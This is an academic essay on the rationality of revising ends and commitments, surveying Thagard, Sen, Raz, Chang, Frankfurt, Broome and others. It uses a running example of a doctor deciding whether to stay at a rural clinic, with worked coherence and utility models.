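Thagard (2001) states the underlying problem exactly in *How to Make Decisions*. The agent divides the factors into those she accepts and those she rejects. She satisfies a positive link by accepting both of its factors or rejecting both, and a negative link by accepting one and rejecting the other. The most coherent division is the one with the greatest total weight of satisfied links.

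Suppose Ines has three goals, with invented priorities: serving the district (0.4), being near her sister (0.4) and enjoying city life (0.5). Staying at the clinic helps with the first two, and taking the hospital post helps with the third. Each of these three connections is a positive link with weight 1. A negative link of weight 1 connects staying with taking the post, and one of weight 0.5 connects serving the district with city life, since the two are hard to combine. A priority works like a positive link to something she always accepts. Including the priorities, the weights add up to 5.8.

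| What Ines accepts | What this leaves unsatisfied | Weight satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Staying, the district, her sister | Priority of city life (0.5) | 5.3 |
| The hospital post, city life | Priorities of the district and her sister (0.8) | 5.0 |
| Staying and all three goals | City life's links with the post (1) and the district (0.5) | 4.3 |

No other division does better than the first. Ines stays and gives up city life as a goal, although it began as the highest priority of the three.

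Checking every division becomes impractical for large networks, so Thagard and Millgram's program, DECO, approximates the answer. Each factor is a unit with an activation between −1 and 1. All activations start at 0, except that of a special unit, which stays on and feeds the goals that have a priority. The program then updates all the units together until they stop changing. A common update rule for such networks is

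new a = (1 − d)·a + net·(1 − a), if net > 0
new a = (1 − d)·a + net·(1 + a), if net ≤ 0

where a is a unit's activation, d is a rate of decay, and net is the sum of the activations of the units linked to it, each multiplied by the weight of the link. If d is 0.05 and the program scales every weight by 0.05, a unit comes to rest when

a = n / (1 + |n|)

where n is the same sum with the unscaled weights. DECO treats a final activation above 0 as acceptance and one below 0 as rejection. The last column below gives the result if Ines's sister moves abroad and that goal drops out of the network.

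| Factor | Priority | Final activation | Without her sister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the district | 0.4 | 0.52 | −0.21 |
| Be near her sister | 0.4 | 0.50 | |
| Enjoy city life | 0.5 | −0.16 | 0.52 |
| Stay at the clinic | | 0.59 | −0.41 |
| Take the hospital post | | −0.43 | 0.48 |

One can check the first set of figures by hand. Staying receives 0.52 from the district and 0.50 from her sister. It also receives 0.43 from the rejected post, because a negative activation through a negative link counts in its favour. The sum is 1.45, and 1.45 / 2.45 is 0.59. The activation of city life rises to about 0.3, then falls below zero as staying gains on the hospital post.

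Nothing in the expected-utility table matches the last column. In that model, the departure of Ines's sister could also change Ines's decision, but the clinic's survival would still have a utility of 10. In the network, Ines loses both the decision to stay and the goal of serving the district.

Thagard and Millgram give a fuller example, about a decision theorist called Howard who is deciding whether to accept an offer from Harvard. If his priorities are scientific understanding, his family's happiness and his own happiness, the network favours moving. If he also values his and his family's comfort for its own sake, it favours staying.

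They add that a new goal can make old ones more coherent. An academic torn between teaching and research might decide to write a book based on a course, which would serve both. Ines could similarly offer to train the city hospital's students at her clinic. DECO would show the improvement, but its designers acknowledge that it does not explain where new goals come from.

The symmetry of the links creates a problem. Rejecting both factors satisfies a positive link, so deciding against the hospital post counts as a reason to stop wanting city life. This can be a healthy way of coming to terms with a decision, or it can be sour grapes, where someone devalues what they can't have, and the network cannot distinguish the two. The network also doesn't represent a lasting change in Ines. Her priority for the district is 0.4 in both columns, and if her sister came home, running the program again would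 restore her devotion. The program changes how much a goal counts in a particular decision, but the priorities remain inputs.

### Whether revision needs a fixed standard

This raises the general objection that a person can rationally revise an end only by judging it against something that is not itself under revision. Frankfurt argued that people can ask how they should live only if they already care about some things. So it seems that at least one end must always be given.

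Schmidtz accepts that people need a fairly stable place to start but compares it to a launching pad, which a rocket leaves behind. In his example, the starting point is the biological urge to survive. People who have something to live for are more likely to keep the will to survive, so the urge gives them a reason to acquire further ends. Once they have these ends, survival matters as a means of pursuing them. Each end in this circle then has a justification, including survival. Frankfurt did not require the starting point to be permanently fixed.

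The claim that every revision leaves something fixed does not imply, as the objection requires, that the same thing stays fixed through every revision. A carpenter repairing a floor has to stand on some of the boards, but he can replace them all by moving around. Ines can specify her work in light of her love for her sister this year, and next year reconsider what she owes her sister in light of her work. Richardson adds that no particular principle has to stop the reasoning. In the passage Garver quotes, the deliberator decides when to stop.

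The remaining fixed standard that could keep the agent from stopping wherever she likes is the way she reasons. Reath develops a view of this kind from Kant in *Setting Ends for Oneself through Reason*. On this view, reason requires people to choose their ends by a certain procedure, though it does not prescribe any particular non-moral end. They should examine an end's merits critically, be able to state the reasons for it, check their judgments against other people's, and reach judgments that are stable over time. Reath holds that a sound judgment of value is just one that results from such a procedure, so the procedure does not have to track values that exist independently. Humeans reply that any standard for assessing ends must itself come from desire.

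If Reath is right, something does stay fixed, as the objection claims, but it is a way of reasoning and not an end. This standard allows many different ends. A property developer who wanted the clinic closed might have examined his reasons, discussed them with friends and held the same view for years, and coherence would not rule out his end either. Reasoning of this kind can show Ines that a particular end does not fit with her others, but it may not show that everyone who reasons well would share her ends.

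### Whether specification is only a search for means

An instrumentalist can grant that Ines reasoned well about the authority's offer but deny that she reasoned about her end. On this interpretation, she wanted to serve the district and worked out that caring for people who cannot travel would be a good constitutive means of doing so. Schmidtz thinks people can choose final ends, but he agrees with part of the objection. A man can think hard about which tie to wear while taking it for granted that he will wear a suit, and deciding to run two miles doesn't change the end of getting exercise.

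These examples suggest testing whether the agent would accept a substitute. If the runner hurts his knee, he can use an exercise bicycle and lose nothing he wanted, because his end was always exercise. Suppose the authority now offers Ines a post in which she would care for far more people in the district, all of whom have cars. If caring for those who cannot travel was only her way of serving the district, she should be willing to exchange it for a better way. If she refuses because she would be failing the people she set out to help, then the specified end has replaced the vague one, and she now pursues it for its own sake.

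The instrumentalist has two replies. The first, which Fehige made about Richardson's politician, is that Ines already had the more definite end and only discovered it. This must be true in some cases, but before the authority's offer she may have had no disposition either way, and then she had nothing definite to discover. The second reply is that she did acquire a new end, but used reason only to find what would best serve all her ends taken together. Much of Richardson's account can be restated in these terms, since Ines chose the specification partly because it left time for careful practice and for her sister.

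The difficulty with this translation is identifying which ends the reasoning serves. At the start, one of Ines's ends is too vague to determine whether the night service or the daytime practice would satisfy it better. By the time she can compare them, she has made that end more definite, perhaps by deciding that one good day a month with her sister is enough. A modeller who wants to hold her ends fixed can use either the ends she had before deliberating, which do not determine the choice, or the ends she had afterwards, which already contain the result of the deliberation.

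## The case that commitments are not goals but limits on choice or sources of reasons

Richardson and Thagard let Ines reason about her ends, but the result still enters her decision as something she wants to bring about. Some philosophers and economists think this misrepresents commitment. A man who refuses to read his wife's letters need not be trying to make people open fewer letters. On these accounts, a commitment affects choice without ranking outcomes. It may remove options, rule out acting on certain reasons, or give a person new reasons.

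### Sen's three assumptions about the self

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen brought commitment into economics in his 1977 article "Rational Fools", where he contrasted it with sympathy. If hearing about torture makes you ill and you act to stop it, you act from sympathy, because your own welfare is at stake. You act from commitment when the torture makes you feel no worse but you think it wrong and are ready to do something about it. Pauer-Studer (2006) points out in *Identity, Commitment, and Morality* that Sen's definition covers more than moral principle, since it also fits someone who follows the rules of a club.

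Sen later separated three assumptions that economists had run together under the name of self-interest. Cudd, in *Commitment as Motivation*, sets them out roughly as follows:

- Self-centred welfare: a person's welfare depends only on what she herself consumes.
- Self-welfare goal: her only goal is to maximise her own expected welfare.
- Self-goal choice: she chooses whatever best serves her own goals, and other people's goals count only as far as hers include them.

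If Ines is happier when her patients recover, her welfare is not self-centred, though she might still be pursuing only her own happiness. If she stays in the valley expecting to be less happy there than in the city, she violates the assumption of a self-welfare goal. The standard model can represent both cases because a utility function can represent any goal, so the 10 it assigned to an open clinic never had to measure her welfare.

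Self-goal choice is harder to give up, because the whole calculation depends on it. In *Conclusion*, Peacock distinguishes the commitment of "Rational Fools", which violates the self-welfare goal, from a later kind, which violates self-goal choice. Sen's argument for the later kind draws on cases like this one. Ines and Tomas, the doctor in the next valley, each decide whether to lend the other an ambulance at weekends, and each wants only the best for their own patients. If both lend, each group of patients gets a benefit of 3, and if neither lends, each gets 2. If only one lends, the lender's patients get 1 and the borrower's get 4.

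Ines's patients do better if she keeps her ambulance, getting 4 instead of 3 if Tomas lends his and 2 instead of 1 if he doesn't. The same is true for Tomas and his patients. If both doctors choose strictly by their own goals, they therefore end up with 2 each when they could have had 3. Sen thinks they might both lend because each recognizes that the other has goals too, and both follow a rule that suits them jointly. Ines's goal is still the health of her own patients, but she no longer chooses by that goal alone. In *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, Sen (2005) maintains that people can have good reason to follow such rules even when their own goals are unselfish, as these doctors' are.

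### The last apple in the bowl

Sen also described a kind of choice that no fixed ranking of the options can produce. A dinner guest can take the last apple in the bowl or take nothing, and out of politeness she takes nothing. If the bowl had held two apples, she would have taken one. Let x be taking nothing, y taking one particular apple, and z taking the other. If C(S) stands for what she chooses from a menu S, then

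C({x, y}) = {x} and C({x, y, z}) = {y}

The first choice requires u(x) > u(y) and the second requires u(y) > u(x). Sen saw nothing wrong with this, though economists would ordinarily call it inconsistent, because adding an apple she doesn't take has reversed her choice between the other two options.

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, show how to model such a guest. They represent a norm as a list N of pairs (S, w), each meaning that the norm forbids choosing w from menu S. The permitted part of a menu is then

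A(S) = { w in S : (S, w) is not in N }

and the guest chooses whatever she ranks highest in A(S). Her list contains a single pair, ({x, y}, y). She can rank y above z and z above x all evening, and the norm accounts for the rest.

If Ines's commitment works this way, it removes "take the city post" from her menu before she compares her options. Her choice is then the same whether the city's pleasures would have raised that option's score to 9 or to 90.

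A modeller who writes the norm after seeing a person's choices can fit any behaviour, by forbidding everything the person didn't choose. Bossert and Suzumura require only that the norm leave at least one option on every menu. But once the modeller has fixed the norm, choices can refute the model. A person reveals one option to be at least as good as another if she picks the first from a menu on which the norm permits the second. Bossert and Suzumura prove that some ranking fits her choices, given the norm, exactly when she picks from each menu every permitted option that she has revealed to be at least as good as every permitted option on that menu. Suppose the norm forbids taking the last apple, and the guest takes nothing from a bowl with two apples but takes an apple once somebody adds a pear. She has revealed that the apple is at least as good as nothing and as the other apple, so she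 should have taken it the first time. No ranking combined with that norm can account for her choices.

Choices can also depend on the menu when no commitment is involved. In another of Sen's examples, you would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay at home if he offered you a choice of tea or cocaine, because you have learned something about him from the longer menu. An ordinary model represents this as a change in your beliefs, as it would if Ines lost interest in the hospital on learning that it paid doctors a bonus for discharging patients early.

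### Acts a person cannot bring herself to perform

A guest who leaves the last apple out of politeness could still take it. Frankfurt was interested instead in acts that a person finds unthinkable. He describes a mother who concludes, after careful thought, that it would be best to give up her child for adoption, and decides to do so. When the moment comes, she can't bring herself to hand over the child, even though she still thinks it would be best.

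Frankfurt calls this volitional necessity and distinguishes it from compulsion. An addict who can't refuse a drug may hate the craving and regard it as something that happens to him. The mother can't give up her child because of what she cares about, and when she discovers this limit on her will, she accepts it as her own and wouldn't want to be rid of it.

A modeller can represent the limit with the same formula by letting A(S) be the acts that are thinkable for the agent. But the mother's case shows that an agent may not know in advance which acts those are. A model that only ranked the mother's options would predict the adoption, while one that removed adoption at the start would leave out her deliberation about it. If Ines accepted the city post in good faith and then couldn't bring herself to sign the contract, she, like the mother, would have ranked her options correctly but misjudged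 which of them she could take.

Volitional necessity explains conduct better than it justifies it. A bigot may find it unthinkable to eat with certain neighbours, and wholeheartedly endorse his inability, without having any good reason to refuse. Volitional necessity also covers only some commitments. Chang allows that some may be volitionally necessary but argues that others are up to us. Most people who stay in a job out of commitment, for example, could leave if they chose.

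### Reasons for not acting on a reason

A commitment might leave all of Ines's options open but restrict the grounds on which she chooses among them. Joseph Raz developed the idea in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975). In one of his examples, Ann hears late in the evening about an investment that she must accept or refuse that night. She is too tired to trust her judgment, so she refuses without assessing the investment's merits. Her tiredness gives her a reason not to act on the considerations for and against investing, though she doesn't think it makes the investment a bad one.

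Raz calls a reason of this kind exclusionary, meaning that it is a reason not to act for some other reason. Another of his characters, Colin, has promised his wife that he will make decisions about their son's education solely in the son's interests. An expensive school would force Colin to stay in his job, though he longs to resign and write a book. His wish to write the book is a good reason to choose a cheaper school, but his promise excludes that reason.

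In its simplest form, the model adds up the reasons that remain:

score(A) = Σ w(r), summed over the reasons r for A that are not excluded

Excluding a reason differs from giving it less weight. Under Bratman's half-weight policy, Ines would still leave if the city's pleasures were worth 8, because leaving would score 9 and staying 8. If her commitment excludes those pleasures, leaving scores 5 however much they are worth.

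An exclusionary reason excludes only the reasons within its scope. Ines's commitment might exclude salary and comfort but not her own safety, so she would ignore any pay rise but leave if someone threatened her life. The excluded reasons also remain genuine. Colin may regret his unwritten book, and Ann's friend may be right that she missed a bargain, even though neither Colin nor Ann decided wrongly. A modeller who gave the book a utility of zero would treat it as no reason at all, and would also get Colin's other decisions wrong, since his promise doesn't stop him from considering the book when he chooses a car.

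Raz thought that decisions, like promises, have this structure. Once Ines has decided on the clinic, her decision is a reason to go there and a reason to disregard at least some of the considerations against going. The examples support this claim about decisions less well than they support the general idea. Ann's tiredness and Colin's promise to his wife justify them in ignoring the merits. But when Ines thinks about her career on a quiet Sunday, she isn't tired and may not have promised anyone anything. Anyone who holds that her decision alone excludes good reasons for leaving has to explain how it can do that.

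### Reasons that the will creates

Chang attributes a larger power to the will, but within strict limits. In her example, Harry is $50 short for a theatre ticket, or needs a kidney. You may have a special reason to help him if he is your partner, but not if he is your barista. She thinks your commitment to your partner explains the difference. She means her account to cover projects as well as people, so it applies to Ines's clinic.

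The commitment Chang describes is an inward act. Unlike a promise, it needs no recipient, so one can commit oneself to Brad Pitt while alone in the living room. She sets four conditions for an account of this act. A person must be able to commit herself by deciding to. The commitment must be able to begin at a particular time and then persist. Making it must sometimes be rationally optional. And it must explain why the person has reasons that she would otherwise lack.

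Most familiar mental states fail one of these conditions. Nobody can come to believe or want something just by deciding to. People can form intentions by deciding to, but intending to cut off your thumb at noon gives you no more reason to do it. Chang thinks Bratman's policies of treating certain considerations as reasons come closest to meeting the conditions, but she poses a dilemma for them. If Harry's need is not already a reason for you, then treating it as one is a kind of pretence, which a clear-headed person would avoid. If it is already a reason, your policy doesn't explain why.

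Chang concludes that to commit oneself is to will something to be a reason, which she compares to stipulating what a word means. A philosophy teacher who wants a word for papers that are clearly written, interesting and insightful can decide to call them "glig", and the word then has that meaning for her. Likewise, Ines can will that the valley's need for a doctor be a reason for her to stay. Chang calls reasons made this way "voluntarist" and reasons that don't depend on the will "given". She calls the view that there are both kinds hybrid voluntarism. A voluntarist reason holds only for the person who made it, so Ines's commitment gives a doctor in another country no reason to move to the valley.

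The will can create a reason only where the given reasons have "run out", meaning that they don't fully determine what the person has most reason to do. This can happen when neither option is better but the two aren't equal. If the clinic and hospital posts were exactly equal, an extra $1,000 a year from the hospital would settle the choice. If it doesn't, then on Chang's account the posts are either incomparable or "on a par", which means comparable but neither better, worse nor equal. The given reasons also run out when they favour one option by no definite amount. A voluntarist reason may then narrow the gap but can't change which option the person has most reason to choose. Suppose an oncologist on the brink of a cancer vaccine would lose the creativity she needs if she had surgery to donate a kidney. Committing herself to Harry gives her some reason to donate the kidney to him, but she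 still has most reason to keep it.

A single utility function can't represent Ines before she commits herself, because her preferences are not complete. A modeller can use a set of functions instead. Let every function in the set give staying 8, and let them give leaving anything from 5 to 11, depending on how much the city's pleasures count. A small raise shifts that range to 5.1–11.1, and the functions still disagree. By committing herself to the clinic, Ines in effect selects a function on which staying wins. If the hospital's offer were good enough to score between 9 and 15, every function would favour it. She could select the one with the smallest gap, but she would still have most reason to leave. (The set represents incomparable options in the same way as options on a par, so it loses a distinction that matters to Chang.)

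Chang's restriction answers much of Bratman's worry that people might create reasons from nothing, because willing can never make a bad option the best one. A critic could say that when the given reasons run out, Ines may simply pick a post, and that picking creates no reason. Chang replies that there can be a given reason to exercise one's will instead of tossing a coin, namely that it is good to take control of what one has most reason to do. This shows why it would be good to have the power but not that people have it. To show that they do, she tries to eliminate the alternatives, and her argument there depends heavily on her fourth condition. If shared history and mutual reliance already explain why you have a reason to give Harry a kidney, we don't need the will to explain it. This objection is weaker in Ines's case, because in the spring before she moves she has no history with the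 valley and nobody there relies on her.

If an act of will creates a commitment, the will can also undo it. Chang accepts this, but adds that giving up a commitment may still have downsides, because commitments lead people to act in ways that others come to rely on. If Ines gives up her commitment to the clinic, the nurse who moved to the valley because of her still has a claim on her.

### Whether a limit is a goal under another name

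Many decision theorists would reply that Ines has been pursuing goals all along. The polite guest, they would say, wants an apple and also wants not to be greedy. If we describe her options fully, one utility function covers both dinners, assigning 2 to taking one of two apples, 1 to taking nothing and 0 to taking the last apple. Similarly, Colin wants to decide in his son's interests, and Ines, once committed, simply values staying more. This is the same method that earlier kept Ines's utility function constant as her behaviour changed over the years, now applied to a single choice.

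Sen accepted part of this. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), he argues that a suitably formulated theory of maximising can take account of the act of choosing, including who does the choosing. In his example, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host led her to the most comfortable chair, but she won't race the other guests to it. She ends up in the same chair either way, so her attitudes make sense only if the outcome includes how she got there. But Sen denies that a person who maximises some function must be pursuing her own goals. The function may just summarise the combined effect of her goals and the rules she follows.

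Philip Pettit, in a 2005 article on Sen, thought this conceded too much. He accepted that commitments can modify a person's goals but found it highly implausible that they can displace them, because the idea that people act on their own goals is close to the core of how we ordinarily explain action. If Ines lends Tomas the ambulance for the sake of his patients, their health has become one of her goals. Cudd presents the problem as a dilemma. If the motive comes from outside Ines, lending the ambulance doesn't express her agency, and if it comes from inside her, it hasn't displaced her goals.

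Cudd tries to escape the dilemma with "tacit" commitments, which regulate behaviour without becoming conscious. For instance, Ines might lower her voice in the waiting room without aiming at anything. This is realistic, but Pettit can accept it because goals need not be conscious either.

Pauer-Studer defends Sen by making his claim less dramatic. Someone who has struggled for years to publish a book may give up writing and become a musician, and nobody finds this paradoxical. She expects the objection that the new goal is still the musician's own, while Sen's critics worry about people adopting the goals of others. She answers that a person has a social identity, which may include other people's aims, and also a more abstract identity as someone who can examine her own reasons. Ines can let Tomas's goals guide her without losing herself, if she has thought about it and endorses it. But if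 Ines's endorsement makes the act hers, Pettit may say that she has made Tomas's goal her own.

Schmid (2005), in *Beyond Self-Goal Choice*, agrees with Pettit that a person who literally acted on somebody else's goals would be eliminating herself. He still sides with Sen against self-goal choice, because some goals are shared. Ines and Tomas may together want both valleys to have an ambulance, and each does a part. They hold that goal jointly, so Ines isn't acting on a purely individual goal or on his. This account fits the ambulance case well but helps less with Ines's commitment to the clinic, which she could have made alone. Commitment also still involves ranking outcomes, although the pair now does the ranking.

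Daniel Hausman, also writing in 2005, traced much of the dispute to the word "preference". He proposed that economists use it for a ranking that takes into account everything the person considers relevant. Commitment and sympathy then both help to shape her preferences, and she never chooses against those preferences. However, economists who adopt this definition can no longer infer from Ines's decision to stay that staying makes her better off. Their habit of making that inference was one of Sen's original complaints.

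Sen gave a further example in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). You are enjoying the sun in a window seat on a plane when your neighbour asks you to lower the blind so that he can play a computer game. You think the game is silly and that he would do better to read the news, but you lower the blind. Sen holds that you have declined to impose your own goal, without adopting your neighbour's. Pettit can answer that your goal was to be considerate. Both descriptions fit what you did, so we cannot tell from the example which is correct.

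### One lie to prevent two

Treating a commitment as a goal and treating it as a limit lead to different choices when a single breach would prevent several others. Robert Nozick made this point about rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Someone whose goal is to minimise violations of rights will violate one right to prevent two violations, but someone who treats rights as limits on her own conduct will not.

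Some of Ines's commitments clearly work as goals. If she is committed to keeping the clinic open, and closing on Monday to mend the boiler would prevent two closures in the winter, she should close on Monday. But suppose she is also committed never to lie to a patient, and one day a patient asks her whether the clinic might shut. If she answers truthfully, word will spread, two anxious patients will ask her the same thing a week later, and she expects that she will lie to calm them. If she lies to the first patient, nobody else will ask.

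Most people who take a commitment to honesty seriously would say that Ines must tell the truth both today and next Monday. If she could settle now that she will tell the truth on Monday, someone who merely counted lies would agree, because the total would be zero. The case separates goals from limits only if Ines treats her later lies as something she can predict but not settle now. It also can't arise if lying to a patient is unthinkable for her in Frankfurt's sense, because then the prediction that she will lie is false.

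| What the model maximises | If she lies today | If she tells the truth today | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest lies by anyone | −1 | −2 | Lie |
| Fewest lies by Ines | −1 | −2 | Lie |
| Fewest lies by Ines, counting today's three times | −3 | −2 | Tell the truth |
| No lie by Ines today, whatever happens later | ranks last | ranks first | Tell the truth |
| Fewest lies, with lying today off the menu | not scored | −2 | Tell the truth |

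Counting only Ines's own lies would favor telling the truth today if a colleague were going to tell the two later lies, but here all three lies are hers, so the goal has to specify the time as well as the person. Counting today's lie three times favors telling the truth when that leads to two later lies, but not when it leads to four, because telling the truth then scores −4 and lying scores −3.

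The triple weight also moves with the date, so next Monday Ines will count that day's lies three times and last week's only once. Today she scores the course of events with one early lie at −3 and the course with two later lies at −2, but next Monday she will score them at −1 and −6. Her utilities are constant within each decision, but her ranking of the two courses will reverse in a week without any new information, and she can predict this today.

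A modeller can remove the exchange rate by ranking any lie today below everything else. This gives the right answer however many later lies are at stake, but it violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition. Suppose Ines prefers telling the truth and having a pleasant evening to telling the truth without one, and prefers either to lying. Continuity requires her to accept some tiny chance that she will lie in return for a good enough chance of the pleasant evening. If she would refuse every such gamble, no ordinary utility function represents her preferences.

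Removing the lie from the menu avoids both problems. Ines can rank one lie above two on both Mondays, and even wish that she had been the sort of person who lied the first time, while the limit keeps her from acting on that ranking. But somebody has to specify the limit as well as the ranking, and the limit may be too rigid. Unless it contains an exception, it forbids her to lie even to a murderer who asks where one of her patients is hiding. The approach also fails when every option is forbidden, as when Ines has committed herself both to keeping a patient's secret and to answering his wife's questions about him. Bossert and Suzumura exclude such dilemmas from their model by requiring that something always remain on the menu. A maximising model cannot represent them either, because a finite menu always has at least one best option.

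Exclusionary reasons and willed reasons settle the case only once Ines specifies what she has undertaken. If her commitment excludes only convenience and embarrassment, she may still act on the fact that one lie would prevent two, and that reason may outweigh her reasons for honesty. To rule out the lie, her commitment must exclude that reason too. On Chang's account, the answer depends partly on what Ines has willed. If she has made each patient's question a reason to answer that patient truthfully, she has a reason to be honest with the man in front of her and none to deceive him for the sake of next week's patients. If she has instead willed that there be as little lying as possible, she has created a reason to lie to him.

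Rewriting the limit as a goal can therefore produce the same decision in any one choice where a finite number of later breaches is at stake, but only if Ines's goal refers to herself and to the present moment. "That I do not lie now" is a different goal each time she acts on it. A modeller who wants her utility function to stay the same from one Monday to the next has good reason to keep her ranking of outcomes separate from the limit on what she will do.

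## Whether rationality forbids giving up an end

Suppose Ines intends the clinic to stay open for five years and believes it will only if she applies for a grant this week, but she doesn't intend to apply. Her thinking has gone wrong, whether her commitment is a goal, a plan or a limit on choice. She could correct it by deciding to apply or by giving up her intention to keep the clinic open, but it is not obvious whether rationality permits the second option.

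### Stating the norm

The norm that Ines breaks applies only to means that the agent believes necessary. If Ines had several ways of funding the clinic, she could reject any one of them and still be coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds two restrictions. First, the agent must believe that *intending* the means is necessary. A dentist may know that she cannot pull a tooth without causing pain, but she need not intend the pain, since she will pull the tooth whether or not she intends the pain. She does have to intend to use her instruments. Second, the agent must believe that intending the means is necessary now. A new doctoral student need not yet intend to file the paperwork for her degree, because she can trust herself to form that intention when the time comes.

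Write I(E) and I(M) for a person's intentions to achieve an end E and to take a means M, B for her belief that she will achieve E only if she now intends M, and R(…) for "rationality requires of her that …". The norm against instrumental incoherence then has two forms:

Narrow scope: I(E) ∧ B → R( I(M) )

Wide scope: R( I(E) ∧ B → I(M) )

In the narrow form, "required" applies only to intending the means, while in the wide form it applies to the whole conditional. The wide form therefore requires Ines not to have the intention and the belief without also intending the means. She currently violates both forms, but they differ on how she may correct this.

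### The ruler and his rival

A ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he now intends to kill his rival. Under the narrow form, rationality then requires him to intend the killing. If people ought to do what rationality requires of them, he ought to intend it. He would have acquired a justification for murder simply by intending to stay in power. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, because the intention seems to create its own justification.

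Under the wide form, the ruler can comply by intending the killing, by ceasing to believe that it is necessary, or by giving up the intention to stay in power. The requirement does not specify which. Similarly, a doctor who tells a patient not to take two medicines on the same day has not told him to skip the second, even if the patient plans to take the first, because he could skip the first instead. In *Normative requirements*, Broome (1999) drew the underlying distinction between a requirement that connects a person's attitudes and a reason for any one of them.

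Bootstrapping depends on two assumptions, that the requirement has narrow scope and that people ought to do what rationality requires. Most defenders of the wide form avoid bootstrapping by denying the first, so they have to accept that Ines becomes coherent as soon as she gives up the clinic, even if she does so only because she hates filling in forms.

### Objections to the wide form

One objection is that the three ways out are not equally rational. Suppose the ruler can't bring himself to commit the murder and persuades himself, without any new evidence, that his rival is harmless. He now satisfies the wide requirement, but by wishful thinking. Dropping the end also looks more like escaping the requirement than complying with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) describes a reply on which the wide requirement only identifies incoherent combinations,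 while separate norms restrict what a person may base an attitude on. The ruler breaks one of those norms by basing a belief on what suits him. A similar norm might forbid Ines to drop the clinic merely because she notices that she hasn't applied for the grant, but it would not forbid giving up an end on other grounds.

The next objection concerns ends that a person cannot give up. If the ruler can change neither his ambition nor his belief, he can become coherent only by intending the murder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* explains that if he ought to be coherent, and if people ought to do whatever is necessary for doing what they ought to do, then he ought to intend the murder. Bootstrapping therefore returns for ends that are fixed in the strongest sense, such as those that interested Frankfurt.

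Defenders can question the principle that if an agent ought to do something, he ought to take the necessary means to it. Professor Procrastinate ought to review a certain book, and he can't review it unless he accepts the commission. But if he accepts, he will almost certainly never write the review, so perhaps he ought to decline. Bratman replies differently, arguing that people have a reason to be coherent because coherence is part of governing oneself. A ruler who can't revise his ambition isn't governing himself in that part of his life, so he doesn't have this reason there. Brunero objects that the ruler may not know he is stuck. If he thinks the matter through and decides on the murder, he does seem to be governing himself, and so to have the reason after all. Bratman also has to accept that an agent with an unalterable end can be irrational in refusing the means even though he has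 no reason to intend them.

Raz relies on a more permissive principle, that people have some reason to do anything that would bring them into line with the reasons they have. If the ruler has a reason to be coherent, he therefore has some reason to intend the murder, since that is one way to become coherent. Broome offers a counterexample. You have a reason not to be hungry this afternoon, and you could avoid hunger by eating the lunch in front of you or by killing yourself, but you plainly have no reason to kill yourself. In *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise* (2005), Raz answers that this isn't plain, because you may have such a reason, but one so weak compared with your reasons to live that nobody would normally mention it.

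If Raz can accept that result, defenders of the wide form can accept that the ruler has a tiny reason to intend the murder. If they can't, they have grounds to reject Raz's principle, as Rippon (2011) does. In *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, Way argues that three serious objections to the wide form depend on an assumption about the reasons behind the requirement that defenders need not make. The ruler example is a more serious problem for the narrow form than these objections are for the wide form.

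### Whether anyone has a reason to be coherent

Broome thinks that rationality requires people to intend what they believe necessary to their ends. Whether they have any reason to do what rationality requires is, for him, a further question, and Broome (2007) found no satisfactory argument that they do. He rejected the suggestions that being rational helps people achieve what they ought to achieve and that it consists in responding correctly to reasons. In *Replies*, Broome (2015) leaves room for a better answer, but insists that it isn't enough for rational people to see their rational activity as valuable, since someone who counts the blades of grass in a lawn may mistakenly see her counting as valuable too.

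Niko Kolodny argues that the requirement only appears to have authority. On his account, someone who calls Ines irrational is pointing out what she already thinks she has reason to do. If Ines believes she has good reason to save the clinic, she will conclude that she should apply for the grant. The pressure she feels comes from that judgment, which may be mistaken.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests Kolodny's account with the example of a woman who intends to kill her boss and knows she ought to give up the plan. Instead, she decides to poison the office coffee, which she believes is necessary for killing him. She has gone against her own judgment about her reasons, yet she seems to have corrected one fault, and Kolodny's account has trouble explaining which one.

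Kolodny has also tried to explain incoherence as a sign that at least one of a person's attitudes goes against her reasons. This works for the ruler, who ought not to aim at power by such means. It works less well if Ines's reasons permit her either to stay or to leave. They then permit her to intend to save the clinic, and also permit her not to intend to apply for the grant. Neither is wrong by itself, but she is still incoherent if she combines them while believing that the application is necessary.

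Raz denies that there is a special norm about means and ends. When it is irrational not to take the means, he thinks the person has failed in her general capacity to recognise and respond to reasons. Often, though, not taking the means isn't irrational. A smoker may intend to give up, believe that he can do so only by stopping at once, and still be working up the nerve to begin. Someone else may intend to retire to the seaside in twenty years, never intend any means to it, and abandon the idea after ten years without ever having been irrational.

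The seaside example is compatible with the careful statement of the norm, because this person doesn't believe that he must intend a means now. Raz's deeper objection is that having an end gives a person no reason to pursue it, so Ines's reasons to apply must come from the worth of the clinic. She had such reasons only if the clinic is worthwhile, in which case they remain after she loses interest.

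Sylvan's *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* also rejects a separate instrumental norm, but by arguing that philosophers have misdescribed much of the reasoning it was supposed to govern. If I knock before entering your room because I respect your privacy, knocking is what respecting your privacy consists in on that occasion. I needn't be using the knock to bring about a state of affairs in which your privacy is respected. The same might be true when Ines goes out at night to a patient she has promised to look after. Staying in bed would then be wrong because it would be disloyal, and calling the visit a "means" would miss this.

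### Where the norm could get its authority

James Dreier argued that no desire could ground the instrumental norm. A Humean might say that Ines should take the means to her ends because she wants to be the kind of person who does. But suppose she wants the clinic to survive, knows that applying for the grant is necessary, and is unmoved by this. If we give her a second desire, to do what the instrumental norm requires, applying is a means to satisfying that desire too, but knowing that a means is necessary still doesn't move her. A third desire, to satisfy the second, would leave her in the same position.

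Lewis Carroll published a similar puzzle about logic in 1895. A tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but not its conclusion. Achilles offers a further premise, that if the others are true then the conclusion is true. The tortoise accepts this too and still refuses to draw the conclusion. The instrumental norm can't function as one more end, just as a rule of inference can't function as one more premise. Likewise, in the expected-utility model, adding "that I maximise expected utility" to the outcomes Ines values would not make her choose the act with the higher score.

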